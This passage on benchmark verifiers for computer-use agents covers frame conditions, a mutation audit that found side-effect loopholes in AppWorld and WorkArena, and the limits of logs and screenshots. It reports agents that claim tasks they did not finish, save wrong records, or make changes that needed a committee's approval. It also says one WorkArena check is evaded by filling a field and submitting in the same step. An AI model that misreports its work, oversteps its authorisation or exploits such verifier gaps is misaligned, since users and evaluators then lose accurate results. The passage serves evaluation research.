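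Computer scientists divide the requirements for a correct run into a postcondition, which is that the requested change happened, and a frame condition, which is that nothing else changed. For the expense claim, the postcondition requires a new $240 claim, while the frame condition rules out a second copy, a claim for the wrong employee and any edit to an existing record.

Two queries cover the frame condition for one table:

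```sql
SELECT * FROM claims EXCEPT SELECT * FROM claims_before;
SELECT * FROM claims_before EXCEPT SELECT * FROM claims;
```

The first query lists every row that is new or different after the run, and it should return only the requested claim. The second lists every old row that has disappeared or changed, and it should return nothing. The verifier would have to run both queries on every table the agent could affect, including those for payments, attachments and messages.

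*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. In each of its 507 cases, the verifier compares the final data with the complete state expected for that task, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects without needing a separate rule for each possible mistake.

Full comparisons can reject correct runs, because normal use of an application changes more than the task requests. Opening an email may mark it as read, and saving a record usually updates a timestamp. A task may also have several correct results if the user left a detail open. Khurdi (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *No Task Fails Every Time* by repeating identical action sequences on fresh copies of a business database. Only columns holding clock times differed between the copies. Khurdi's verifier compares every row before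 and after a run but ignores a list of columns that may vary.

A check can instead list the changes the user authorised and flag all others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, which 11 models attempted through software commands instead of a GUI. One task was to reply to a customer's email about an outage, but a model might also comment on a linked internal ticket, which the user hadn't authorised. Among runs that met the task's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

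That figure depends heavily on 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent was supposed to ask a question first. Any change it made before asking counted as unauthorised, and these tasks had no goal that it could fail. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%. The designers also built each task to tempt the agent to do too much, so even 4.1% may not match the rate in ordinary office work.

### An audit with planted mistakes

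Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the two benchmarks enforce the frame condition. The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers put known faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich edited each benchmark's reference solution, a sequence of actions that completes the task, by hand. Some edits left out work or changed a value, while others kept the requested work and added an unrequested change.

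Each edited run used the benchmark's normal actions. A separate check read the application's data before the benchmark's own verifier graded the run. Abrich counted a pass as a false positive only if this check confirmed the planted mistake. The check matters because an edit may have no effect. For example, liking a song twice can leave a single like.

| Planted mistake | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Harmless or unconfirmed passes | False positives |
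|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena, checked once after submission | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Both verifiers checked the postcondition well, rejecting every run with missing or wrong work except nine in WorkArena. Those nine were harmless because the omitted field already contained the requested value. All 42 confirmed false positives involved an unrequested change.

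**Duplicate writes in AppWorld.** AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as a payment service and a music player. Agents operate these apps through software commands, but AppWorld's tests read stored data the way a GUI benchmark's tests would. The audit covered 48 tasks (three versions of each of 16 templates), and its planted change repeated the last write.

In one AppWorld task template, the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. A run that repeated the last request created a fourth, along with an extra notification, and still passed AppWorld's tests. The tests checked that existing requests were unchanged, but they put the new requests in a lookup table with one entry per coworker, so the two identical requests became one entry.

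The other affected template involves adding songs to a queue. Its test compared sets of songs, which ignore repeats, so a song that appeared twice counted only once. The duplicates passed in all six tasks of these two templates. In three other templates, a repeated write also added data, but the tests rejected it. In the remaining 11, repeating the write added no counted change, which explains the 33 unconfirmed passes.

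Abrich repaired each affected template by adding one test, called a count assertion. The dinner test required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. The music player test required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

The repair covers only the number of records. Abrich also applied it to 13 older agent runs that had passed the original tests, and it rejected none of them, including one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked.

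**A flag that disappeared in WorkArena.** WorkArena tests agents in ServiceNow, a web application that companies use to manage internal requests. In its form tasks, the verifier compares the requested fields with the saved record. To detect changes to any other field, it relies on a script in the form's page that sets a flag when the agent makes such a change. If the verifier finds the flag, it rejects the run.

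The flag that the verifier looks for exists only in that page, and it is normally lost when submitting the form loads a new one. In 36 edited runs, the agent's actions filled an additional field and submitted the form, and the verifier ran once afterwards. It passed all 36, although the separate check found the unwanted value in the saved database record every time.

BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, normally calls the verifier after every step of a run. Abrich tested this arrangement on the same 12 fields, with the additional field filled either first or last:

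- All 12 runs that filled the additional field first ended with no reward.
- The four runs that filled a drop-down list last also ended with no reward.
- The eight runs that filled a text or reference field last received full reward.

The likely cause is that a browser registers a drop-down choice immediately but registers typed text only when the user leaves the field, which here happened with the click on the submit button. The script then set the flag just before the page disappeared. An agent that fills a field and submits the form within one step also avoids the intermediate checks, because the verifier runs only at the end of each step.

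Abrich made a version of the verifier that stores the flag outside the page. This version rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct ones. Comparing the untouched fields of the saved record with their default values might also fix the problem, but Abrich did not test this.

Abrich chose the audit's planted mistakes after reading the verifiers' code, so the results establish that the gaps exist but don't estimate how often real agents fall into them. The 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields in two kinds of form. Another 48 scheduled comparisons produced no usable result, mostly because of a problem with serial numbers or a field that did not accept input. Abrich's company develops tools that check the effects of automated actions, but the code and evidence are public.

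Older AppWorld results give limited evidence about natural mistakes. Among 249 runs that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 in which the agent sent the same request command twice. In six of those, the database held two identical requests. All 29 runs failed AppWorld's tests, so none of the duplicates led to an undeserved pass. But the runs came from other templates, and at least nine had a test that counted the new requests.

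The gaps could also affect training, because some developers use a benchmark's verdicts as rewards. Three published methods train on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner template. Under their formulas, the run with the duplicate gets the same reward as the correct run, so training would neither encourage duplicates nor correct an agent that already sends them.

### Failed runs that leave damage behind

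Frame conditions also matter when the agent fails. An agent that gives up without changing anything wastes some of the user's time, but one that stops halfway through editing a patient's record may leave an error for someone to find and repair. A benchmark that records only success or failure scores both runs as zero.

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, separate these cases. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them older systems for medical practices and business administration. Each run starts on a fresh virtual machine, and the verifier compares files, database records and other selected data before and after it. The result depends on whether the agent reported completing the task and whether it left an acceptable state:

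- A valid success is a reported completion with the correct result and no unwanted changes.
- An invalid success is a reported completion with a wrong result or an unwanted change.
- A valid failure is an incomplete run that leaves the monitored data in an acceptable state, usually unchanged.
- An invalid failure is an incomplete run that leaves unwanted changes.

Atomicity is the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure. The term comes from databases, where an atomic operation either happens completely or has no effect.

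In one of the invalid successes, an agent had to add a new patient to a dental practice's system. It reported success and returned a plausible record. The database contained the patient, but with the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A check that only looked for a new patient would have passed this run.

With instructions written by experts, six agents produced these results, in numbers of tasks out of 28:

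| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Atomicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 64% |

GPT-5.4 had perfect atomicity because it completed almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more useful, but three of its 25 reported completions were invalid, as were eight of Kimi K2.5's 20. Neither atomicity nor the number of valid successes is enough to choose an agent, and how much weight each deserves depends on how hard a wrong record is to repair.

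Reintjes and colleagues also replaced the experts' instructions with ones that a model had written from a screen recording. Claude Opus 4.6 then had 14 valid successes instead of 22, but its atomicity stayed at 89% because most of the lost successes became valid failures. The success rate alone would have shown the decline, but not that it caused no additional damage overall.

The "invalid" categories mix different problems. Some tasks only ask the agent to look something up, and a wrong answer counts as an invalid success even if the agent changed nothing. The table therefore does not give the number of runs that corrupted data. The verifier could also miss damage, because it compares only the files, records and settings that the designers chose to monitor.

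Each agent attempted each task once with each set of instructions, which is a serious limitation because a single run can easily miss rare damage. In one of Khurdi's tasks, an agent working through software commands had to stop before making a change that required a committee's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change anyway in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage.

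## What can logs and network traces prove?

A database query can find two identical expense claims, but the rows alone rarely show why there are two. The agent may have pressed the button twice, or the browser may have resent a single request after losing its connection. Logs record events as they happen, so an evaluator can use them to tell these cases apart. But engineers use the word "log" for several kinds of record, and each is evidence of a different event.

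### Four records called logs

| Record | Who writes it | What an entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The harness, the software that connects the model to the computer | The agent issued an action, such as a click at certain coordinates |
| Network trace | The browser, or a recorder attached to it | The browser sent a request, and received the listed response if there is one |
| Access log | The web server | A request reached the server, which replied with the listed status code |
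| Event log | The application's own code | The program reached the line where its developers chose to record the event |

A click in the action log may have missed the button. An access log usually contains the address of each request and a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. It rarely contains the values entered in a form, so it can show that someone submitted a claim but not that the amount was $240. A network trace can include those values.

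An event log is easy to read because it uses the application's own terms, but those terms can be misread. An event called "claim submitted" could mean that the page accepted the form or that the server stored the claim, depending on where in the code the developers log it.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) bases every verdict on an event log. Its six mock websites, including a marketplace and a rail ticket office, record an event whenever they register a step. They also log clicks and key presses, but these do not count towards success. In one task, the agent must buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, which requires seven events: choosing the two cities, the date, the train and the tariff, adding the ticket to the basket, and paying. An agent that chooses the wrong tariff but gets everything else right meets six of the seven conditions and scores zero.

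The log also shows when agents misreport or fail to report their results. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the OpenManus harness, reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the log confirmed only 59% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the OpenHands harness, made the opposite mistake and did not report finishing 18 of the 87 tasks that the log confirmed.

These events show what the page registered, which may differ from what a server stored. WebPageBench keeps the basket and login in browser storage and doesn't send payments anywhere. The events are enough for a mock shop, but in a real shop an order could still fail after the same "added to basket" event.

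### One form submission, link by link

Filing the $240 claim involves seven events. The agent clicks the button, the browser sends a request, the server receives it, the application validates the data, the database stores the claim, the server returns a response, and the browser draws the confirmation. The table below shows which records would normally exist if the chain stopped after each event, assuming the application writes to its event log just after storing a claim. The action log contains the click in every row.

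| Last event to happen | Network trace | Access log | Event log | Claim in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Request sent | Request, no response | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Request received | Request and rejection | Request and rejection | Nothing | No |
| Data validated | Request, usually an error | Request, usually an error | Nothing | No |
| Claim stored | Request, no response | Request, often a success code | Claim stored | Yes |
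| Response returned | Request and success code | Request and success code | Claim stored | Yes |
| Confirmation drawn | Request and success code | Request and success code | Claim stored | Yes |

A verifier that reads only the network trace cannot distinguish a request lost on the way to the server from a response lost on the way back, because the trace is the same in both cases. If the request was lost, there is no claim, and the agent should try again. If the response was lost, the server has stored a claim, and trying again may create a duplicate.

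A success code does not prove a commit either, because the server returns whatever its developers programmed it to return. A server that puts claims in a queue can report success before it stores anything, and a bug can hide a failed write. Many sites respond to an invalid form with code 200 and the same form with an error message. They send code 302, which redirects the browser to another page, only when the submission succeeds. Some pages display the confirmation before the response arrives, which is one cause of false confirmations.

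*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. For each task, a person completed the steps and identified the request that would commit the result. When an agent's browser issues that request, ClawBench copies its contents and blocks it before it reaches the server. A model then judges the run by comparing it with the person's, using video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions.

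A run can therefore pass even though the shop never received an order. The blocked request is good evidence of what the agent tried to submit, and blocking it lets Zhang and colleagues test agents on real sites without buying anything. But the request can't show whether the site would have accepted the order. The bank might have declined the card, or another customer might have just taken the appointment.

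### How WebArena-Verified scores a recorded run

WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's audited edition of WebArena, scores changes to a website from the network trace. According to *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a finished run consists of two files. One holds the agent's final response in a fixed format, and the other holds the trace in HAR (HTTP Archive) format, a standard way of recording a browser's requests and the server's responses.

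ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains that every task has one check on the agent's response, and that tasks involving a change typically add one or more checks on the trace. For such a task, scoring works as follows:

1. The verifier reads the agent's response, which must declare the right type of operation and the right outcome.
2. It searches the trace for requests to the expected address, with any headers (extra information sent with a request) that the task specifies.
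3. It takes the last match, unless the task's settings allow any match, and compares the method, the submitted data and the status code with the expected ones.
4. The run passes if all the checks succeed.

For the expense claim, the expected event might be a POST request (the usual type for submitting a form) that contains the amount 240.00 and receives status code 302.

The project's descriptions of this method differ. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues write in the abstract of *WebArena Verified* (2025) that they "verify backend state for state-changing tasks". The package page for the released software, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), describes evaluators that "operate on agent responses and captured network traces". The settings listed in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* cover the address, headers, query parameters, submitted data, status code, event type and method. They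 include no database query and no way to fetch a page after the run.

So the released tool checks what the browser sent and which status code the site returned. In a well-built application, these are strong indirect evidence of the backend state, but the tool does not read that state directly. The abstract may describe a different version or use "backend state" loosely. Checking traffic instead of backend state matters most when a site returns a misleading status code. HAR files can contain the full response, including an error message, but the documented check compares only the status code. It expects 200 unless the task specifies another code, and many sites also return 200 when they reject a form.

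The method's main advantage is that it keeps the evidence in a file, so if ServiceNow finds a mistake in a check, it can correct the check and rescore old runs without restarting the websites. The original WebArena scripts often had to read the site after the run, so a tester who had since reset the site would have to run the agent again. Each new result also includes checksums, short codes that identify the exact versions of the scoring program and the task data. Checks that don't use the page layout also keep working when the layout changes.

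ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* lists things that network traces cannot verify, such as the text and appearance of a page and the state of programs running in the browser. The list does not mention that a server can accept a request without storing the change.

### A correct post that is missing from the trace

An agent can also make the right change without sending the expected request. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with their agent Baya in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Baya turns a task into a program that calls a prepared set of website operations instead of clicking through pages.

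One kind of task is to create a post on Postmill, the forum software in WebArena. WebArena-Verified may check for success by looking in the network trace for a particular form submission followed by code 302. Baya can create the same post using a different address, method or arrangement of data. The run then fails even though the forum holds the requested post, because the trace does not contain the request that the verifier needs. Some of Baya's operations do use a browser in the background, but the benchmark records only its own browser session, so it misses those requests too.

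Chow and colleagues therefore scored Baya by outcome. For tasks that change a website, they used the original WebArena scripts with the corrected instructions from WebArena-Verified. For tasks that only require reaching a page, they asked the agent to return information found only on that page. They also gave credit to the browser agents in their comparison if a run passed either these checks or WebArena-Verified's own. This protects the browser agents from unfair rejections by one set of checks, but it also raises the chance of a false positive.

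Baya mostly bypasses the GUI, so it isn't a typical computer-use agent, and a benchmark of GUI skills could reasonably exclude its method. But a computer-use agent that opens a terminal and calls the forum's API would run into the same problem. If the instruction asks only for a post, a grader that fails that agent produces a false negative.

WorkArena has a similar weakness even for agents that use the browser. When an agent submits a form, a script saves the new record's identifier in that browser's storage, and the verifier looks for it there. Abrich ran the verifier outside the submitting session, and it failed the run even though the record was in the database.

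### What the server sent and what the agent saw

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, test agents in software that changes while they work. In one task, the agent must approve an insurance claim. It opens a page showing the policy's reimbursement limit, and the system then changes the limit in the database without an announcement. The correct payment is:

approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

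The test works only if the agent saw the old limit before it changed. If the limit changed earlier, the agent never had an outdated value, so its success doesn't show how it handles one. The final database can look the same in both cases, so EnvOS keeps separate records of the pages the server sent, the observations the model received, the change in the database and the agent's approval.

A server's access log shows only what the server sent. The harness may fail to pass a screenshot on to the model, and the model may receive information without using it. In an earlier set of exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 5 had to book a clinic appointment after the location changed. It received the text of each page directly but had to open a file to see the screenshot. In nine runs, the server sent a page with the new location before the final step. Sonnet 5 opened the screenshot in six of them and booked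 correctly each time. In the other three, it received only the text and used the old location. The access log could not have distinguished the correct bookings from the wrong ones, because the server sent the new location in every case. Nine runs are too few to conclude that the screenshot made the difference.

The records can also contradict each other. Kadu and colleagues discard a run if the event log records the change but the database row is unchanged. To test whether their checks would detect other contradictions, they edited copies of archived runs. In one copy, the database held the new limit, but every policy page the server sent afterwards still showed the old one. This run passed their checks. A screenshot from such a run would accurately show the page, but the limit on it would no longer match the database.

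In another copy, they cut the list of steps short, removing the approval step. The checks again accepted the run as a correct success, because they examined the listed steps without testing whether any were missing. The absence of an entry is evidence that something didn't happen only if the log is complete.

In a broader test, Kadu and colleagues had a Gemini-based agent design and generate the corrupted copies. EnvOS caught 25 of 39 and accepted 12 as clean, while simple checks of the raw logs caught four and accepted 30. EnvOS also rejected three of 16 valid runs. These figures are rough because Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts. Still, comparing several records seems to catch far more faults than simple log checks, while missing many.

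Archived records sometimes lack the fact needed to decide whether a run succeeded. In the older clinic tasks, the agent could book the nearest later appointment if the requested one was taken. None of the 82 archived attempts recorded every appointment that was free at the time of booking, so a second scoring program could not fully confirm any of the 46 successes. Only new runs could supply the missing evidence. WebArena-Verified's rescoring has the same limit, because a corrected check can use only what the original trace captured.

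### Order, sources and attempts

Logs are often the only evidence of the order of events, which sources an agent consulted, and how many times it tried something. Like other facts about how the agent did the task, these should affect the score only if the task depends on them.

The order of events can determine whether an action was correct. An agent that approves a claim just before the limit changes has used the correct limit, but approving the same amount a minute later may be a mistake. A database might store the time of the approval but not the time when the agent read the policy. Combining several logs can fill that gap, but sorting events by timestamp can be unreliable. A simple checker that did this missed both of the edited EnvOS runs in which the approval came before the change. The main EnvOS checks, which also use the application's own history, caught them. WebPageBench cannot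 score order directly because its verifier tests each condition separately.

In ten insurance runs, nothing on the approval page indicated the new policy limit. Claude Opus 5 reopened the policy and approved the right amount in all ten. Sonnet 5 reopened the policy in one run and approved the right amount in one. When the approval page displayed the current policy, Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in nine of ten runs, but it requested the policy record again in only eight.

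Kadu and colleagues record these requests without requiring them. Requiring the agent to look up the policy again would have failed at least one of those nine correct approvals, even though the current limit was already on the page. That requirement would be fair if it came from the user or the law. For example, if a bank tells its staff to check a customer's identity record before every payment, a correct payment without that check is still a failure.

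The number of requests in a log can differ from the number of changes the application commits. In another edited EnvOS run, the access log showed two approval requests, but the application recorded one approval. The main checks required at least one request and passed the run, while the simple checker required exactly one and rejected it. Kadu and colleagues count the pass as a miss but acknowledge that their written rules refer to approvals, not requests.

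If the server ignored a repeated approval request, rejecting the run seems harsh, since the customer has one correct approval. Repeated requests should affect the score when each has its own effect, such as sending another text message or using up one of three login attempts. The documented check in WebArena-Verified requires at least one matching request, so a run with two identical posts could pass even though the trace contains both.

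A check can unintentionally require the agent to take a particular route. In an example from ServiceNow's documentation, the agent must open a certain product page. The expected event also requires the referer header, which gives the address of the previous page, to match the shop's search page. An agent that found the product through a category menu would fail, although the instruction never mentions searching.

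WebPageBench has a similar risk because it requires intermediate events. Its hotel task asks for two guests, and one condition for success is an event from the guest counter. If a site opened with two guests already selected, an agent could correctly leave the counter alone, and the event might never occur.

Emelyanov and colleagues let the designer of each task choose how the verifier checks quantities. By default, it checks only the last quantity, so an agent that puts three items in the basket and then corrects the number to two passes a task that requires two, but an agent that starts with two and adds a third fails. If the task is meant to test an intermediate action, the designer can instead accept any matching event in the log.

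## Which actions can be confirmed only on screen?

When an agent sends a message in WeChat, the Chinese chat app, outside testers cannot query the servers that receive it. If the verifier cannot read the app's own storage either, its only evidence is the message on the screen. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that imitates commercial phone apps, includes a simulated WeChat that keeps a chat log, so its verifier can look the message up. Whether sending a message can be confirmed only on screen therefore depends on what the verifier can read, even if the agent's taps are the same in both apps.

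An action is screen-only for a verifier if a screenshot or accessibility tree would differ depending on whether the action's clicks took effect or did nothing, but every log, file and database the verifier can read would be the same either way. Giving the verifier access to one more table or log can be enough to change the classification.

In benchmarks that use commercial apps, actions can often be confirmed only on screen. Kong and colleagues list five earlier phone benchmarks whose apps depend on outside servers, and none of the five has deterministic scoring. Such apps require real accounts and hide their internal state, so benchmark designers often have a model judge the run.

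### Five kinds of screen-only result

| Kind of result | Example task | Where the result exists | Complete once the screen shows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock form that stores nothing | Submit feedback on a static test page | In the page, if anywhere | Yes, within the test |
| Form on an outside server | File a claim on another company's portal | In a database the verifier cannot read | Only if the portal stored the claim |
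| Filter, selection or open view | Show only the late invoices | In the open page | Yes, if the page has applied it |
| Unsaved edit | Change the title of a slide | In the program's memory | Only if the task does not call for saving |
| Rendered appearance | Keep a label inside its box | In the picture the program draws | Yes for the appearance, but the file may need saving |

A verifier can trust a good screenshot much more for the invoices than for the claim. With a filter or a layout, the display is the result or a direct picture of it. A result on an outside server exists apart from the screen, which may show it incorrectly.

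Tests often use mock forms because they are easy to build and harm nobody. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) includes a privacy benchmark with an imitation of Google Forms. A model built it from instructions that called for static pages that keep submissions only in the browser's local storage and then show a success message. No server receives the form, so a verifier without access to that browser can confirm the submission only from the message. Other mock forms can look the same but leave a record outside the browser. In *AgentTell* (2026), a study of what browser agents reveal through their behaviour, one form sends the submitted value to an endpoint that records it before returning a confirmation page.

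An agent can fully complete "Submit the feedback form" on a static page, because no later step can fail. If the task is "Register me for the conference", the agent can complete it only within the test, since nobody actually gets a place at a conference. The verifier should still pass that run, because the agent did everything the test made possible.

For a claim on an outside server, the verifier may find better evidence than the confirmation page, such as the claim's entry in the account's history. A confirmation email in an inbox the verifier can read would be a record outside the interface, although it too is only the portal's report.

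Some sites put a filter in the page's address or request a new list from the server, and then a network trace contains the filter. Other sites hide rows that the browser has already loaded and send nothing to the server. Either way, if the user asks to see the late invoices, the task is complete when the list shows them, and the agent has nothing to save. *ProBench* (2025), a phone benchmark, treats some tasks this way by having a model judge whether the current screen fully answers the user's query.

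Whether an unsaved edit is enough depends on what the user asked for. Submitting a form would be a mistake if the user asked the agent to fill it in and leave it for review. But if the user asks for a new address on their account, typing it into the box without saving it doesn't update the account.

Appearance is the one kind of result that more database access rarely helps to confirm. *RecreationWorld* (2026), in which agents rebuild existing applications, checks web pages against statements about a screenshot, such as that the first tab has a solid purple background with white text. That statement describes the page when it first opens, with the first tab selected, so a correct page could fail the check if the screenshot is taken after a click on another tab.

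Many tasks require both a stored file and a correct appearance. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for training computer-use agents, the evaluator checks that an exported PDF exists, then opens it and compares its contents with the source. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on software testing, similarly requires a programmatic check to pass and adds a visual check, because an earlier safety benchmark showed that programmatic checks can miss failures visible only in the rendered output.

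### How safety benchmarks score clicks that leave no record

Safety benchmarks often involve actions whose consequences would occur on an attacker's server, so their designers have to score an earlier event. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) places misleading pop-ups on local copies of websites and tests whether agents fall for them. One pop-up leads to a fake sign-in page. The agent counts as compromised as soon as it types any text there, whether or not it submits the form.

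That rule doesn't require the missing server record. A malicious page can send each keystroke as the user types it, so the typing may already do the harm, and the action log is enough to confirm the typing. The rule would be wrong for an expense claim, where typing the amount achieves nothing by itself.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) studies interface designs that steer users towards choices they may not want. Its recording tool adds listeners to the browser that log clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The tool has to collect these logs during the run because the browser usually closes once the agent finishes.

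In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a judge model reads the steps that the agent executed and decides whether it did something unsafe, such as submitting data to a harmful site. The judge must call the behaviour unsafe when in doubt. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid missing harm, but it probably makes the judge flag more safe runs, and an unsafe verdict does not establish that the data reached anyone.

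Other harmful actions do leave a readable state. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), one task is to disable a computer's firewall, and the verifier runs a command to check whether the firewall is active. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) uses a phone test environment that saves screenshots, accessibility trees and the agent's actions alongside a trace of the system's state, so a detector can look for changes in the background as well as on the screen.

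None of these benchmarks reports what share of its submissions or clicks leave no record outside the interface. The nearest figure is from MobileWorld, which scores 10 of its 201 tasks (5.0%) through callbacks, event records that Kong and colleagues added to some apps. This is a poor estimate of how common screen-only actions are, because the designers chose the apps and replaced most of those that had closed servers, which removed many screen-only actions from the count.

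The boundaries of that category are also unclear. Kong and colleagues' mail app, which appears in 61 tasks, writes a callback record whenever the agent sends an email. The published totals for phone storage may therefore include some tasks that depend on such a record.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,800 successful runs on synthetic websites and found that most steps were navigation, inspection, scrolling or local text entry, while only a few wrote to the database. These figures don't show what share of tasks can be confirmed only on screen, because a task with one database write among thirty steps can still have a fully recorded result.

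### Evidence that disappears before the check

Many verifiers run only after the agent stops, which can be too late to check volatile state. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that debugs a program. The agent sets a breakpoint, a marked line at which the program should pause, and then runs the code. When the program pauses depends on its data, so the verifier cannot schedule a screenshot for that moment. The list of active functions and the values of the variables exist only in memory and are not normally saved to a file. If the program has moved on before the verifier checks it, both the display and the values are gone.

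WorkArena's flag for unrequested edits similarly disappears when the submitted form loads a new page. A filter can also be lost when the agent closes the tab, and a selection can be lost when it clicks elsewhere. If the user wanted the list to stay open, losing the filter is a failure. But if the task was to pause the program at the right line, the agent may have succeeded and the verifier checked too late.

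A check can also come too early. *EchoPath* (2026), a system that stores and replays GUI procedures, compares the screens before and after each action. Its instructions allow the result "pending" when an operation is still settling and nothing is clearly blocking it. A verifier limited to pass and fail would have to score the operation before its outcome was clear.

Designers also need a rule for runs whose evidence is missing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) scores runs on websites by the site's final state and excludes runs for which it has no such evidence. That is fair if evidence goes missing at random, but crashes may be more common in runs that were going badly. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the browser crashes in 20 runs, including four of the successes. Excluding those 20 runs raises the measured success rate from 60% to 70% (56 of 80).

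A verifier can destroy evidence while looking for it. If it opens a customer's record in the agent's tab, it may lose the filtered list it needs to check, and reloading the page can clear a form that the agent was supposed to leave unsent. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes an evaluator that can enter the agent's original workspace with shell, browser and GUI tools. It can therefore see state that a fresh login would not show, but its clicks can also alter the evidence.

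*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces this risk by starting with the least intrusive checks:

1. The verifier first judges from the history of actions and the final screenshot.
2. If they do not settle the matter, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. Only then does it inspect the live machine, preferring read-only commands to clicks in the interface.

Sun and colleagues forbid their web probe to create, edit, send or delete anything, but let it scroll and go back to the previous page. Going back can discard an unsent form or a filter without changing any database record, so a ban on changing data is not quite enough. The probe should also save what it needs from the open page before it navigates.

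Capturing on-screen evidence is easier if the verifier knows in advance what to save. In *SCOUT* (2026), a safety system for computer-use agents, a model reads the task before it sees any attempt and lists where each result would appear, either on the screen or at a particular place on disk. The on-screen items on such a list are the ones to capture first.

A tester can also copy the whole virtual machine, including its memory, and explore the copy without changing the original. Yan and colleagues note that full snapshots take substantial resources and are slow to restore. MCPWorld saves only the applications' persistent data, which is enough to reset a task but would not restore a paused program.

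### Making the application report the event

One remedy is to change the application so that it writes a record when the event occurs. Kong and colleagues adapted MobileWorld's shopping app, Taodian, from an open-source shop by replacing its server with a simple file-based imitation and adding callbacks at important points in the app. One task is to remove some electronic products from the shopping cart. When the cart changes, a callback saves the change to a file, which the verifier reads after the run. When the agent presses the checkout button, another callback records the cart's contents and the shipping details.

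The mail app needed this even more, because it imitates Gmail but has no mail server. When the agent presses "Send", the app sends no email but records the recipient, subject, text and attachments in a local file. The verifier can check that file, so it doesn't have to rely on the app's display alone.

A callback proves only that the app reached a certain point. At checkout, it proves a button press, not an accepted order. The verifier must also check later events, because an agent could remove the right product and then put it back.

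Yan and colleagues apply the idea to desktop programs in MCPWorld, which has 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. They added handlers that respond when a relevant function runs or the internal state changes. In the debugging example, the handler copies the active functions and variables as soon as the program reaches the breakpoint, so the evidence survives even if the agent continues the program a second later.

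They argue that such signals correspond directly and unequivocally to the desired outcomes. That is plausible for a breakpoint, where the pause is the outcome. It is less convincing for a function that sends a message, because the function may start and then fail. The designers therefore have to place the handler after the step that matters. They also need the source code or some other access to the program's internals, which testers of commercial apps usually lack.

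### Testing what the interface currently holds

The other remedy is to read the internal state of the interface while the interface is still open. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 97 types of web component, such as date pickers, sliders and editable tables. Its 2,910 short tasks run on pages built for the benchmark, and each page contains a checker that compares the component's live state with the required one.

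One page shows three similar tables named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to those with the payment status "Late" and the currency "EUR", then click "Apply filters". The checker tests five things:

- The agent changed the Invoices table.
- Its payment status filter is "Late".
- Its currency filter is "EUR".
- The other two tables remain unfiltered.
- The agent applied the filters with the button that belongs to the Invoices table.

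If the agent chooses both filter values and stops, the menus show what the user asked for, but the page has not applied the filters and the run fails. Guan and colleagues distinguish such a draft selection from a committed one. Some components, such as a simple switch, can take effect immediately, so the checker needs only their live value. Others need a click on Apply, Save, OK or Confirm, and the checker counts only the state after that click.

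"Committed" here means only that the component has accepted the value, which is a narrower meaning than it has for the expense claim. A server may not have stored the value, and a reload might remove it. Acceptance by the page is enough for a filter, but for a change of address the same check would show only that the form had taken the new value, not that a server had saved it.

When the state is correct, the page displays a success banner, which ends the task. This largely solves the timing problem because the checker works while the page is open. It also ends the run before the agent can undo a correct result. A verifier that waited for the agent to stop would be stricter in that respect.

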